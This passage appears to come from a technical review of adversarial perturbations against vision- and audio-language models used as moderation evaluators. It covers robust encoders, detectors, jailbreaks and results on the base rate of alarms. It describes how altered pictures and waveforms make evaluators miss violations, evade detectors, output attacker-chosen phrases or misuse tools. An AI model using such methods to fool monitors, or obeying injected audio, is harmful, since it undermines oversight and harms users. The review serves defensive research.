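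With changes of up to 4/255, LLaVA-1.5's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 3.1 with CLIP and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE. A second version of FARE, trained on perturbations half as large, did better on unaltered pictures (109.9) but worse under attack (31.0). TeCoA scored lower than the first version of FARE both on unaltered pictures (88.3) and under attack (35.3).

Sim-CLIP, by Hossain and Imteaj (2024), trains the encoder to produce vectors that point the same way for a picture and its perturbed version. An encoder could achieve this by giving every picture the same vector. Like most methods of this kind, Sim-CLIP guards against that by holding one of the two vectors fixed while adjusting the other. Hossain and Imteaj report that it consistently outperforms earlier robust versions of CLIP, but in later tests by Malik and colleagues it did slightly worse than FARE.

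### Robust training from the start

Malik and colleagues argue that these methods are limited because the new encoder has to stay close to CLIP. In 2026 they instead used a public encoder trained on pictures and captions from across the web, with the pictures perturbed throughout its training. It is the same size as LLaVA-1.5's usual encoder. They then trained LLaVA as usual, so that the projection and the language model learned to interpret this encoder's vectors.

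They scored the captions with CIDEr, the standard captioning metric, which compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same picture and counts the short word sequences they share. Sequences that are rare across the collection count for more, so "surfboard" adds more to the score than "a man". The score is not a percentage and can exceed 100.

The table gives averages over two sets of captioned photographs and four sets of questions, for a white-box attack with changes of up to 8/255. The last row adds adversarial training of the projection and the language model.

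| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with further adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The large-scale encoder scored more than three times as high as FARE when captioning attacked images, and it also did better on unaltered ones. The model still lost more than half of its caption score and half of its correct answers under attack. Further adversarial training reduced the share of correct answers lost to about 39% but hardly helped with captions.

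A weaker test would have made FARE look much more robust. FARE scored 39.0 when the attack used only one reference caption per picture. A stronger attack, which used several captions and retried the pictures on which it had failed, cut the score to 13.0. The large-scale encoder's score fell from 64.1 to 41.6 between the same two tests.

Malik and colleagues conclude that training on pictures paired with text matters more than scale alone. Their evidence is mixed. An encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone scored only 7.3 on attacked captions, but it was also smaller and had seen far less data, so this comparison does not separate the effect of paired text from that of scale. Robust G and Robust H, the encoders from their 2025 ensemble experiments, offer a more informative comparison. Both are larger than the new encoder and had similar web-scale training, followed by adversarial training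 on ImageNet. They scored 34.4 and 32.9, which suggests the ImageNet stage did harm. It seems to have hurt reading most. Robust G correctly answered 22.6% of questions about text in unaltered pictures, compared with 39.0% for the new encoder and 42.9% for CLIP.

### When adversarial training makes a model worse

The further adversarial training in the last row worked only because the encoder was already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the average caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on questions from 54.6% to 36.6%. Both dropped to zero under the stronger attack.

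Their explanation is that CLIP's vectors are too fragile to train on. The encoder was frozen in this experiment, so a perturbation could still change its vectors until they no longer described the picture, and the language model had to give the right answer from them anyway. They suggest that such training destabilises the link between vision and language. The language model may also have learned to rely less on the picture, which would explain why it got worse at describing unaltered pictures.

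Wang, Xie and colleagues had the same problem. They adversarially trained a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder and let the encoder change slowly during training, but they report that the model "completely crashed".

The two groups disagree about whether to keep a robust encoder frozen at this stage. In Malik and colleagues' tests, leaving it unfrozen lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not freeze theirs and still got better results than without adversarial training at this stage, but they did not report results with the encoder frozen.

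### A more favourable result

*Double Visual Defense* also reports much smaller losses. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a larger encoder from scratch on perturbed web pictures, then trained LLaVA on perturbed pictures. Under perturbations of 8/255, LLaVA's score on COCO, one of the two caption sets that Malik and colleagues used, fell from 108.6 to 81.3, a loss of about a quarter. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 52.4% on general questions and from 38.2% to 22.5% on questions about text in pictures.

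Part of the advantage probably comes from the larger encoder and from training at the full 8/255, whereas Malik and colleagues trained at 4/255 and tested at 8/255. But the tests also seem to have differed in difficulty. Although both groups based their attacks on the same earlier procedure, FARE scored 30.4 on COCO in Wang, Xie and colleagues' test and 17.9 in Malik and colleagues'. The two groups used different random samples of pictures and different versions of FARE, so the gap between 81.3 and the 56.2 that Malik and colleagues' best-defended model scored on COCO can't be attributed entirely to a better defence.

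The training budget involves a trade-off here too. A version of the same model trained at 4/255 scored 116.6 on unaltered COCO pictures, eight points more than the version trained at 8/255. It scored only 1.5 points less under the 8/255 attack, but it was 8.5 percentage points less accurate on general questions under attack. The best training budget might therefore differ between a company that wants accurate yes-or-no answers and one that wants good descriptions.

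Robustness also varied by subject. When the encoder worked as a classifier, attacks with changes of up to 4/255 reduced its accuracy from 91.7% to 88.0% on car models and from 37.8% to 5.0% on satellite pictures. A company would have to test a robust encoder on the kinds of picture its policy covers, because good results on everyday photographs may not carry over to pictures of wounds or weapons.

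The encoder took about a week to train on 256 of Google's fourth-generation AI chips. A large company can afford that, but it is a serious expense for a small one, which would probably have to use a public encoder that attackers can also download.

### Forced sentences and jailbreaks

Schlarmann and colleagues wrote that FARE made it impossible for a third party to use subtly altered images against a model's users. This held for the small changes they tested, but not for larger ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make each model output six chosen sentences, using ten pictures per sentence. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the attack always worked with ordinary CLIP and never with a robust encoder. At 16/255, it worked 65% of the time with FARE and 3.3% of the time with their own best model.

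Their model did not describe the pictures accurately at that budget, though. The attack never made it output five of the six sentences, but attempts at two of those five still left its captions scoring only 42 and 52, compared with 114 and 108 at 4/255.

Robust training also made some attacks easier to see. Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that perturbations made against their models were more visible, and at 16/255 some contained legible parts of the target sentence. If an encoder ignores faint patterns, the attacker has to draw something a person would also recognise, so a reviewer who opens the picture would have a better chance of spotting the attack. The researchers based this observation on a handful of examples and did not ask people what they noticed.

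All of the robust encoders reduced the number of toxic answers, although none had been trained against jailbreaks. Malik and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' visual jailbreak. They paired each picture with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic answers. The counts below are for changes of up to 16/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic answers |
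|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 |
| FARE | 274 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 217 |
| The same, with further adversarial training | 196 |

FARE achieved most of the reduction, although it did much worse than the large-scale encoder on captions. Some of the remaining toxic answers may be unrelated to the picture, because the prompts themselves encourage such text.

In 2025, Malik and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that use visibly harmful pictures and writing. The average success rate was 62.4% with CLIP, 55.9% with FARE and 45.4% with Robust H. Robust H's lower rate may be partly due to it being much worse than CLIP at reading text in pictures.

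### Ordinary pictures that become harder to read

Many evaluators check whether a particular object is in a picture, and the POPE benchmark tests this ability on unaltered photographs. Malik and colleagues report F1 scores on POPE, which combine how many of the objects a model finds with how often it is right when it says one is present. LLaVA scored 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE, 74.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.4 with the large-scale robust encoder. Further adversarial training raised the last figure to 84.8. A service that used FARE instead of CLIP would therefore get more wrong answers about ordinary pictures in exchange for protection against attacks that may be rare.

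Robust encoders also perform poorly on some image changes that are not attacks. Malik and colleagues degraded photographs in 15 ways, at increasing severity, and compared captions at the mildest and most severe levels. When they reduced the contrast, the caption score fell by 31% with CLIP and by about 95% with the large-scale robust encoder. With artificial fog, the scores fell by 14% and 61%, respectively. The robust encoder did better under JPEG compression, losing 3% compared with 11% for CLIP.

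The contrast result makes sense if adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences in brightness, because the content of a very dim or hazy picture consists of small differences. An attacker who knows that an evaluator has a robust encoder might do better with a murky picture than with an invisible perturbation. A person can see that a picture is murky, but this isn't a reliable sign of an attack because many legitimate pictures are murky too.

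### From captions to verdicts

These experiments used LLaVA models with language models of about 7 billion parameters and measured captions and answers to questions, not safety verdicts. A caption score can't be converted into a missed-flag rate, because it can fall by half when every description becomes vaguer or when half of them are completely wrong, and these affect a reviewer differently.

Malik and colleagues show both kinds of error in their examples. With FARE, LLaVA described a picture as a bouquet of red roses in a vase before the perturbation, and as a green pepper and a red flower on a staircase after it. With the large-scale robust encoder, it still described a vase of flowers but no longer mentioned roses. The second error is much less serious for a caption, but if the missing detail had been a wound on a man's arm, the evaluator would have let the picture through in both cases.

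A developer could apply adversarial training directly to a judge by using the correct verdict as y_true. For a picture that breaks the policy, the inner step would search for the perturbation that makes the judge most confident that the picture is safe, and the outer step would train the judge to flag it anyway. The training would also need harmless pictures perturbed to look like violations, or the judge could learn to flag anything that seems tampered with. Neither group tried this, but their failures with ordinary CLIP suggest that a developer should start from a robust encoder, and that adding adversarial training to an existing judge could make it worse.

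## Detecting perturbed inputs, and whether longer reasoning helps

Purification and robust training are meant to make the evaluator's report correct despite a perturbation. A detector only has to recognise that a picture has probably been altered, so the service can send it to a reviewer, who can see the wound whatever the evaluator reports. Unlike purification, detection leaves the picture unchanged, so it can't erase small text.

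A detector gives each picture a suspicion score d and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold τ. Its detection rate is the share of perturbed pictures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered pictures that it flags. An attacker who knows about the detector has to mislead the evaluator and keep the score low at the same time:

maximise L(v + δ, t, y_true), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i and d(v + δ) < τ

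A test without the last condition covers only attackers who don't know about the detector.

### Slight changes to the picture

A slight blur or crop hardly affects what a model reports about an ordinary photograph, but it often upsets a perturbation. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, built a two-stage detector on this difference. The first stage makes ten altered versions of the picture, T₁(v) to T₁₀(v), by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking some pixels. It flags the picture if the encoder's vectors change too much:

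average similarity(f(v), f(Tₖ(v))) < τ

The model then describes the flagged picture and all ten versions of it, and the second stage cancels the alarm if the descriptions are close enough in meaning. The researchers set the first threshold to wrongly flag 5% of unaltered pictures, which required no examples of attacks.

In tests on 1,000 photographs with three attacks, the detector caught at least 99.1% of the perturbed pictures on LLaVA-1.5, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer open model, it caught between 91.2% and 98.7%, with 7.0% false alarms. Most of the attacks it missed had barely changed the model's captions, but in moderation one missing detail can hide a violation.

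When Kadvil and colleagues applied the same thresholds to a second collection of photographs, the false-alarm rate rose, so a company would need to set the thresholds on its own generator's pictures. The researchers did not optimise any attack against the detector. One of the three attacks, the 2025 method of Li and colleagues, was designed to survive cropping but not the other changes. The detector still caught at least 95.5% of the pictures altered by that method.

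Malik and colleagues found that, with an ordinary CLIP encoder, random noise affected attacked pictures more than clean ones. This difference could serve as a similar signal, but they did not build a detector on it or report a false-alarm rate. With their best-defended model, noise affected attacked and clean pictures by similar amounts. If that result holds more widely, a company that adopts a robust encoder will lose much of this signal. It could run the check on a separate ordinary encoder, but would then detect only perturbations that affect that encoder too.

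### Unusual vectors and trained detectors

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, looked at where a picture's vector lies in relation to those of known clean pictures. One of their scores is the average distance from the picture's vector z to its k nearest clean neighbours:

d = (‖z − z₁‖ + ‖z − z₂‖ + … + ‖z − zₖ‖) / k

CLIP and similar models map ordinary pictures to a narrow part of their embedding space, so a perturbation tends to push a picture out of it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that this increases the picture's expected distance from a random clean picture. They report reliable detection across several models, including under adaptive attacks. However, an attacker who copies the vector of a real picture might be harder to detect this way, and an unperturbed picture in an unfamiliar style might be flagged by mistake.

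Another option is to train a detector on examples of attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how closely a CLIP-type model associated each picture with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. They reduced these scores to 43 numbers, some of which measured how the scores changed when they slightly shifted or blurred the picture. They then trained a small network on these numbers to tell clean pictures from attacked ones.

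In one test on small images, the detector caught 92.85% of attacked pictures at a 5% false alarm rate. A version without measurements of slight changes or of relations between phrases caught only 74.1%. Adding the slight-change measurements alone raised this to 88.25%. Much of the detector's success therefore came from the same kind of signal that Kadvil and colleagues used.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far mostly report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on one standard attack had an AUC of at least 90% on four others, so it had learned more than features specific to that attack.

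Attacks that took the detector into account were much harder to detect. For the standard attack, AUC was 98.7% in the ordinary test and 82.4% in the adaptive one, which used a slightly different setup. The adaptive results don't include a detection rate, but we can estimate one by assuming that the scores for clean and perturbed inputs follow bell curves of equal width. By this estimate, the detector would catch only about 37% of adaptive attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same method gives about 93% for the ordinary test, close to the measured figure.

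Four distance measures of the kind used in *GeoDetect* scored between 68% and 74% in the same adaptive test. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report better results, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far were comparing these measures with their own detector. Their experiments also used CLIP-type models that choose among labels, and an evaluator that writes descriptions may behave differently.

A simpler rule is to send reviewers the pictures the model is least confident about. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that the rule's AUC ranged from 58% to nearly 100%, depending on the pictures, model and attack. A company that tested the rule in only one setting could easily misjudge it.

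### Drawing the description

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects perturbed images by giving the evaluator's description to an image generator and comparing the generated picture with the original. It encodes both pictures and flags the input if their vectors are too dissimilar. For example, if an evaluator describes a picture of a wounded man as a garden party, the generator will draw a garden party, and the large difference between the two pictures suggests that the description is wrong.

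With one version of the method, the average similarity for LLaVA was 0.74 on clean pictures and 0.63 on attacked ones, and the detector classified 82% of pictures correctly. For BLIP-2, another open model, accuracy was 94% or 99%, depending on the attack. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so if half the test pictures were clean, the false-alarm rate at 82% accuracy could be as high as 36%.

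An attacker could also target the encoder that compares the pictures. If the perturbation makes it encode the original as a garden party too, the original and the drawing will match and the method will raise no alarm. Fares and colleagues therefore choose the generator and encoders at random and slightly alter the encoders' weights each time. They considered an attacker who knows all the available models and tries to make the two pictures match, and report that the method remains useful under adaptive attack.

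Moderation poses two further difficulties. If a description omits only a wound, the picture generated from it could still look very similar to the original. And when the evaluator correctly describes gore, a generator with its own safety rules may refuse to draw it, which leaves no picture to compare with the original.

### When attacks are rare

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures. Suppose instead that 1 picture in 10,000 is perturbed, and that a detector catches 90% of perturbed pictures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million pictures, 100 are perturbed and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean pictures, or 9,999. Reviewers therefore get about 111 false alarms for each perturbed picture caught.

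More generally, if p is the share of perturbed pictures, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Kadvil and colleagues measured this effect on LLaVA with one of their attacks. The last two rows of the table extend their results to rarer attacks, assuming the detector catches every perturbed picture and has a false-alarm rate of 4%.

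| Share of pictures perturbed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% (measured) | 96% |
| 5% (measured) | 57% |
| 1% (calculated) | 20% |
| 0.01% (calculated) | 0.25% |

A better detection rate can't solve this problem, because the detector in the last row already catches every attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% to produce only one false alarm for each attack it catches. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a company would need to test about 33,000 clean pictures without a false alarm.

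A detector with many false alarms may still be worth using. In the earlier example of a service that checks 100,000 pictures, a single evaluator sent 5,850 of them to reviewers. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would add at most about 1,000 more, which could be acceptable if the hidden violations were serious enough.

A second detector could reduce the reviewers' workload. If two detectors had the rates in the first example and made independent errors, sending reviewers only the pictures that both flagged would produce about 1.2 false alarms per true alarm. But the two detectors may be wrong about the same pictures. In Kadvil and colleagues' system, the second stage cleared only roughly a fifth of the first stage's false alarms, or about 1% of all clean pictures.

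Counting alarms by account may also help. If someone submits 20 clean pictures, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging three or more. An attacker who perturbs all 20 would almost certainly have more than three flagged. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a person who makes only misty landscapes might trigger the detector repeatedly.

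### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest measure is to tell the evaluator that someone may have tampered with the picture. Malik and colleagues tried this in captioning tests on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, warning the model either that the picture might be perturbed or that it was, and found only marginal gains. Putting random characters or sentences before the question also did little. An earlier study found that such changes to the prompt helped, but it used a weaker attack.

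The warning changes the prompt but not the vectors that the language model receives from the picture. If those vectors resemble those of a garden party, the model has little evidence of what the picture really shows. The same prompts helped more when LLaVA had a robust encoder, presumably because the vectors retained more of the true scene. Malik and colleagues measured caption quality, so their test doesn't show how well a warned model could flag suspicious pictures for a person.

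### Longer reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and found that letting the models reason longer before answering did not consistently reduce its success. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort, and the average similarity between the model's description and a description of the false scene rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

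The increase is weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse. If the test used 100 pictures, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a difference of six pictures could easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence that high effort did not protect GPT-5.5 much.

Reasoning adds a text r between the picture and the answer, but the model writes both from the same vectors z:

P(r, y | z, t) = P(r | z, t) × P(y | r, z, t)

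If the perturbation has removed the wound from z, reasoning cannot recover it. If traces of the wound remain, reasoning could help the model notice a contradiction, such as sheep riding in a truck with a boat on top, but it could also lead the model to explain the contradiction away. Once the model has written that the picture shows a party, the rest of its answer tends to build on that statement. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 resisted the attack when it answered directly but described the false scene after high-effort reasoning.

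### Taking another look

A model that can crop or enlarge the picture while it reasons has a better chance, because the encoder processes each new view and gives the model new vectors. Kadvil and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence of how much this could help. After their detector flagged a picture, a separate language model read descriptions of the original and the ten altered versions, without seeing the pictures themselves, and wrote a new description from the details that recurred.

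The resulting descriptions were scored by how similar they were in meaning to captions written by people. Under one attack, LLaVA scored 0.27 without the defence and 0.72 with it, the same as on clean pictures. In one case, LLaVA had described a snowy park bench as a coconut beauty product. Most of the altered versions of the picture produced descriptions of a bench in the snow, so the second model discarded the beauty product description.

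Crops alone were enough against that attack, but they didn't help against Li and colleagues' method, where the score was 0.36 with or without them. The full mixture of changes raised it to 0.67. A reasoning model that can only zoom in on parts of a picture might therefore see the same false scene each time.

More views can also reinforce a mistake. LLaVA reported three motorcycles in most of the altered versions of a noisy picture that showed two. The second model detected the disagreement and adopted the majority count, describing three.

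## How altered waveforms mislead audio-language models

Suppose a speech generator produces a voice message in which a man threatens to burn down his neighbour's house. Someone slightly alters the waveform, and the audio evaluator reports that the man is asking about the weather, although listeners still hear the threat. Researchers have produced errors like this since 2018, first in speech-recognition software and later in audio-language models. The attacks resemble those on images, but people could probably hear some of the changes that the studies call imperceptible.

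### From waveform to words

A digital recording is a list of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave at successive moments. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so a ten-second clip has 160,000 values, about half as many as an image input to LLaVA-1.5.

Most models first turn the samples into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch in each short slice of time. An audio encoder turns the slices into vectors, and a language model writes its answer from these vectors and the prompt. If x is the waveform, Φ the conversion to a spectrogram and f the encoder, the encoder's output is

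h = f(Φ(x))

In Qwen2-Audio, an open Chinese model, the audio encoder f comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) point out in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* that sound can reach the language model only through the encoder, and that many developers reuse an open encoder. Every step from the waveform to the answer has a usable gradient.

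Some models add a step that blocks the gradient. They replace each vector e with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and pass on only that entry's number, called an audio token:

token = the k for which ‖e − cₖ‖ is smallest

Here cₖ is the k-th entry in the codebook. A tiny change to e usually leaves the token unchanged, and a slightly larger one switches it abruptly. The gradient of this step is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide a simple gradient search.

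The missing gradients give little protection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, estimated them and attacked 13 open models, three of which rely entirely on audio tokens. One of the three, SpeechGPT, has only 1,000 audio tokens and produced the attacker's phrase 23% to 57% of the time, depending on the kind of phrase. The other models, including two with more than 16,300 tokens each, produced it more than 91% of the time on average. A small set of audio tokens probably leaves the attacker fewer ways to change the input, but it also discards detail that an evaluator may need.

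Audio is also sequential and varies in length. To change a transcript, an attacker has to make the model recognise the right sounds in order, and a short recording leaves less room for that. In a long recording, the unaltered part weakens the effect of the altered part. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer clips to make Gemma-3n, a small Google model, output a claim that it could not hear anything. This worked 97% of the time in one-minute clips and 58% in ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised the rate to 89%.

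### What makes a change hard to hear

Researchers often describe the size of a change by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the strength of the original sound with that of the change. In decibels (dB), it is

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(amplitude of the original / amplitude of the change)

where amplitude means the typical size of the wave's swings. A higher ratio means a fainter change. At 20 dB the change has a tenth of the original's amplitude, and at 40 dB it has a hundredth.

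Whether people hear the change also depends on the sounds around it. In psychoacoustic masking, a loud sound hides a quieter one near it in pitch and time. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a faint one at 1,100 hertz but not at 4,000, and a drumbeat can hide a faint click that follows almost immediately. An attacker can therefore make larger changes where the recording is loud and smaller ones where it is quiet.

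The SNR ignores masking because it averages over the whole recording. If speech has a steady hiss 40 dB below it, the words may cover the hiss, but a listener with headphones might notice it in the pauses. The same energy placed only under the loudest vowels would give the same SNR but be much harder to hear. Ziv and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vadillo and Santana that found such simple measures correlate poorly with people's judgements.

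A perturbation budget can be misleading too. Audio studies often scale samples to run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.02 lets each sample move by up to 2% of the largest possible value. Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1. If the perturbation used its whole budget at every sample, the SNR would be

20 × log₁₀(0.1 / 0.02) ≈ 14 dB

The change would then be a fifth as strong as the speech, and people would probably hear it. In a louder recording, the same budget would be less noticeable.

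### From speech recognition to audio-language models

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the first attack that could make a speech recogniser transcribe ordinary speech as any chosen phrase. Earlier attacks on existing recordings could only target phrases that sounded similar to the original, and others had to create new sounds from scratch. Carlini and Wagner had full access to DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that estimates 50 times per second which character a person is speaking. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and made DeepSpeech produce the exact target transcript every time.

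Carlini and Wagner compared the highest peak of the change with the highest peak of the original waveform. The change's peak was 31 dB lower on average, or about one thirty-fifth of the height, and 95% of the results fell between 15 and 45 dB. They liken 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. People can often hear that noise when the talking stops, so the comparison suggests that the change is faint rather than inaudible.

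Each extra character in the target text made the required change about 0.1 dB louder, so ten more characters raised its peak by about 12%. Carlini and Wagner could also make DeepSpeech produce text at its maximum rate of 50 characters per second, but that required a change only 18 dB below the original, about an eighth of its peak. They could make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence, with a change 20 dB below the music, or return an empty transcript for speech.

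These attacks still matter for any evaluator that reads a transcript, as OpenAI's checks on Sora videos do.

An audio-language model that processes sound directly doesn't depend on a transcript, but an attacker can target more kinds of output. The model might describe a speaker, answer a question or follow what it interprets as a spoken instruction. The attacker may also not know what the user will ask, in which case the perturbation has to work with many prompts.

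### One sound for many recordings

In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) optimised a short sound that, when played before any recording, makes the model give no answer. The speech itself is not altered. They trained the sound on one collection of audiobook recordings and tested it on others.

Longer sounds silenced Qwen2-Audio far more often. A 0.64-second sound never did, a 1.6-second sound did for 95.8% of recordings, and a 3.2-second sound did for 99.9%. The same 3.2-second sound silenced the model on at least 96.7% of recordings from three other English collections and on 74% of German ones. Most attempts still worked when the task was to translate the speech or identify the speaker's gender instead of transcribing it.

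Granite-Speech, an IBM model, was harder to silence with a separately trained sound. A 3.2-second sound worked on 98.5% of recordings when the model always picked the most likely next token, but on only 46% when it compared several possible answers. The second method was set to favour longer answers, which may explain the difference. A company could therefore misjudge how robust its evaluator is if it tested the model with one setting and ran it with another.

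Another sound overrode the prompt, as the image hijacks had, and changed the task the model performed. When Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, about 81% of its responses were in French. When they added the sound, about 96% of the output was in English, and it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary transcript.

The most selective version of the attack silenced Qwen2-Audio for 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. A test that used only men's voices could easily miss it. Limiting the loudness of the attack sound to 0.02 lowered the rates to 85% for women and 13% for men. The same limit had a much larger effect on a version that silenced English speech but not French, lowering its success rate on English recordings from 85% to 22%.

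Ziv and colleagues instead laid a fixed perturbation over the speech, with a budget of 0.02. They used only the gradients of Qwen2-Audio's encoder. For each target phrase, they generated a spoken version and sought one perturbation δ that would make the encoding of any recording resemble it:

minimise the average distance between f(Φ(x + δ)) and f(Φ(x_target)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The researchers compared the two encodings slice by slice, so the perturbation had to reproduce the phrase in the right order. On three collections of unfamiliar recordings, the model transcribed the speech as "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time on average and as "I will delete your data" 91.5% of the time. The rate for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was 72.8%, counting common alternative spellings. Random noise with the same size limit never produced any of the phrases.

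A faint recording of the target phrase would have been a stricter control, because it would have shown how much the optimisation added beyond mixing in quiet speech.

### Answers chosen by the attacker

Chen and colleagues tested a situation closer to automated review, in which the attacker can change the recording but not the user's instructions. They optimised each altered clip with 100 instructions and tested it with 100 others, some written and some spoken. The target phrases included refusals, false statements, web links and claims that the audio was empty. On average, the 13 models produced the attacker's exact phrase 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of phrase.

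Making the evaluator claim that the audio is empty could hide a violation, as a forced refusal could, if the system lets recordings through when the evaluator gives no verdict.

As with images, optimising a clip with a wider variety of instructions made it work on more new ones. In tests on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from the French company Mistral, clips optimised with a single pair of instructions worked on 18% to 65% of new instructions, depending on the target, while clips optimised with many worked on at least 77%. The successful clips drew more of the model's attention to the sound and away from the user's instructions, much like the image attacks that worked on unrelated questions.

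Three of the models could also operate tools, such as a web search or an email program. Chen and colleagues made them take actions the user had not requested in 79% to 96% of attempts on average. The altered recordings still misled Voxtral-Mini in tasks that required two steps, but the model took the unrequested actions less often because it frequently asked the user to confirm before sending an email.

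In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that altered recordings of harmless sentences could make five open models produce harmful text. Average success rates ranged from 46% to 81%, depending on the test and scoring method.

### How well hidden the changes are

These studies call very different changes "imperceptible" or something similar, and few asked listeners whether they could hear them. In the table, full scale means the largest value a sample can take.

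| Study | Size of the change | Evidence about audibility |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Peaks 31 dB below the original, on average | Published clips for readers to judge |
| Ma and colleagues | No limit in the main tests, 0.005 or 0.02 of full scale in others | Spectrograms |
| Ziv and colleagues | Up to 0.02 of full scale | Spectrograms |
| Chen and colleagues | 29 to 30 dB below an echoing version of the original | Automatic quality measures |
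| Dingeto and colleagues | Up to 0.2 of full scale | Six listeners and an automatic measure |

Ma and colleagues write that their amplitude limit keeps the added sound effectively undetectable to listeners. At 0.005 of full scale, the sound still silenced Qwen2-Audio for 97.2% of recordings. But the sound plays for 3.2 seconds before the speech starts, when there may be nothing to mask it, so a listener might hear a faint hiss. Similar spectrograms are weak evidence that two recordings sound the same, because a quiet noise can look insignificant in a spectrogram.

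Chen and colleagues made their changes resemble the echo of a room. The resulting clips scored 3.16 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs to about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that added ordinary noise. However, they measured distortion against a version of the original that already had an echo, so their signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB for speech leaves out the echo. A comparison with the untouched recording would probably give a much lower ratio.

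A listener who compared the altered file with the original might easily hear the added echo. But a reviewer usually hears only one file and has little reason to suspect a voice that seems to come from a tiled room. Chen and colleagues' changes may be better described as unsuspicious than as imperceptible, but the team did not test either claim on people.

Dingeto and colleagues played altered versions of the question "How's the weather today?" to six people, who all recognised the sentence. But the researchers told them the sentence and asked only whether the recording sounded like it. People can recognise a familiar sentence through a lot of noise, so the result doesn't show that the noise was hard to hear. The automatic measure, which predicts how intelligible speech is on a scale with a maximum of 1, suggests that the noise was substantial. The recordings scored about 0.70, compared with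 0.92 for Chen and colleagues' speech clips.

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a separate study with the same main title as Carlini and Wagner's, also tested what people could understand. Its human annotators transcribed altered recordings more accurately than leading speech-recognition systems did. However, they could still have heard noise behind the words, so their accuracy doesn't show that the alterations were imperceptible.

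### Transfer between audio models

There is less evidence on transfer between models for sound than for images. Ma and colleagues trained a separate sound for each of their two models and did not test either sound on the other model. Ziv and colleagues tested only Qwen2-Audio. Their attack makes the encoder represent one phrase as another, which is the audio counterpart of the false scenes that transfer well between vision models. So it might work on other evaluators that use Whisper's encoder without further training, but this remains to be tested.

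Chen and colleagues tried altered clips on three commercial services. Two ran versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, open models that the researchers had used to make the clips. The third ran Voxtral-Small, which has the same kind of audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a larger language model. The table shows how often each service behaved as the attacker intended.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
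|---|---|---|---|
| Claim not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a chosen web link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers sent only clips that had already worked on their own copy of the model, so an attacker who sent every clip would succeed somewhat less often. The first two columns mainly show that an attack on a public model can work on a company's hosted version of it, even when the attacker does not know the exact format of its prompts. They show little about transfer between different models.

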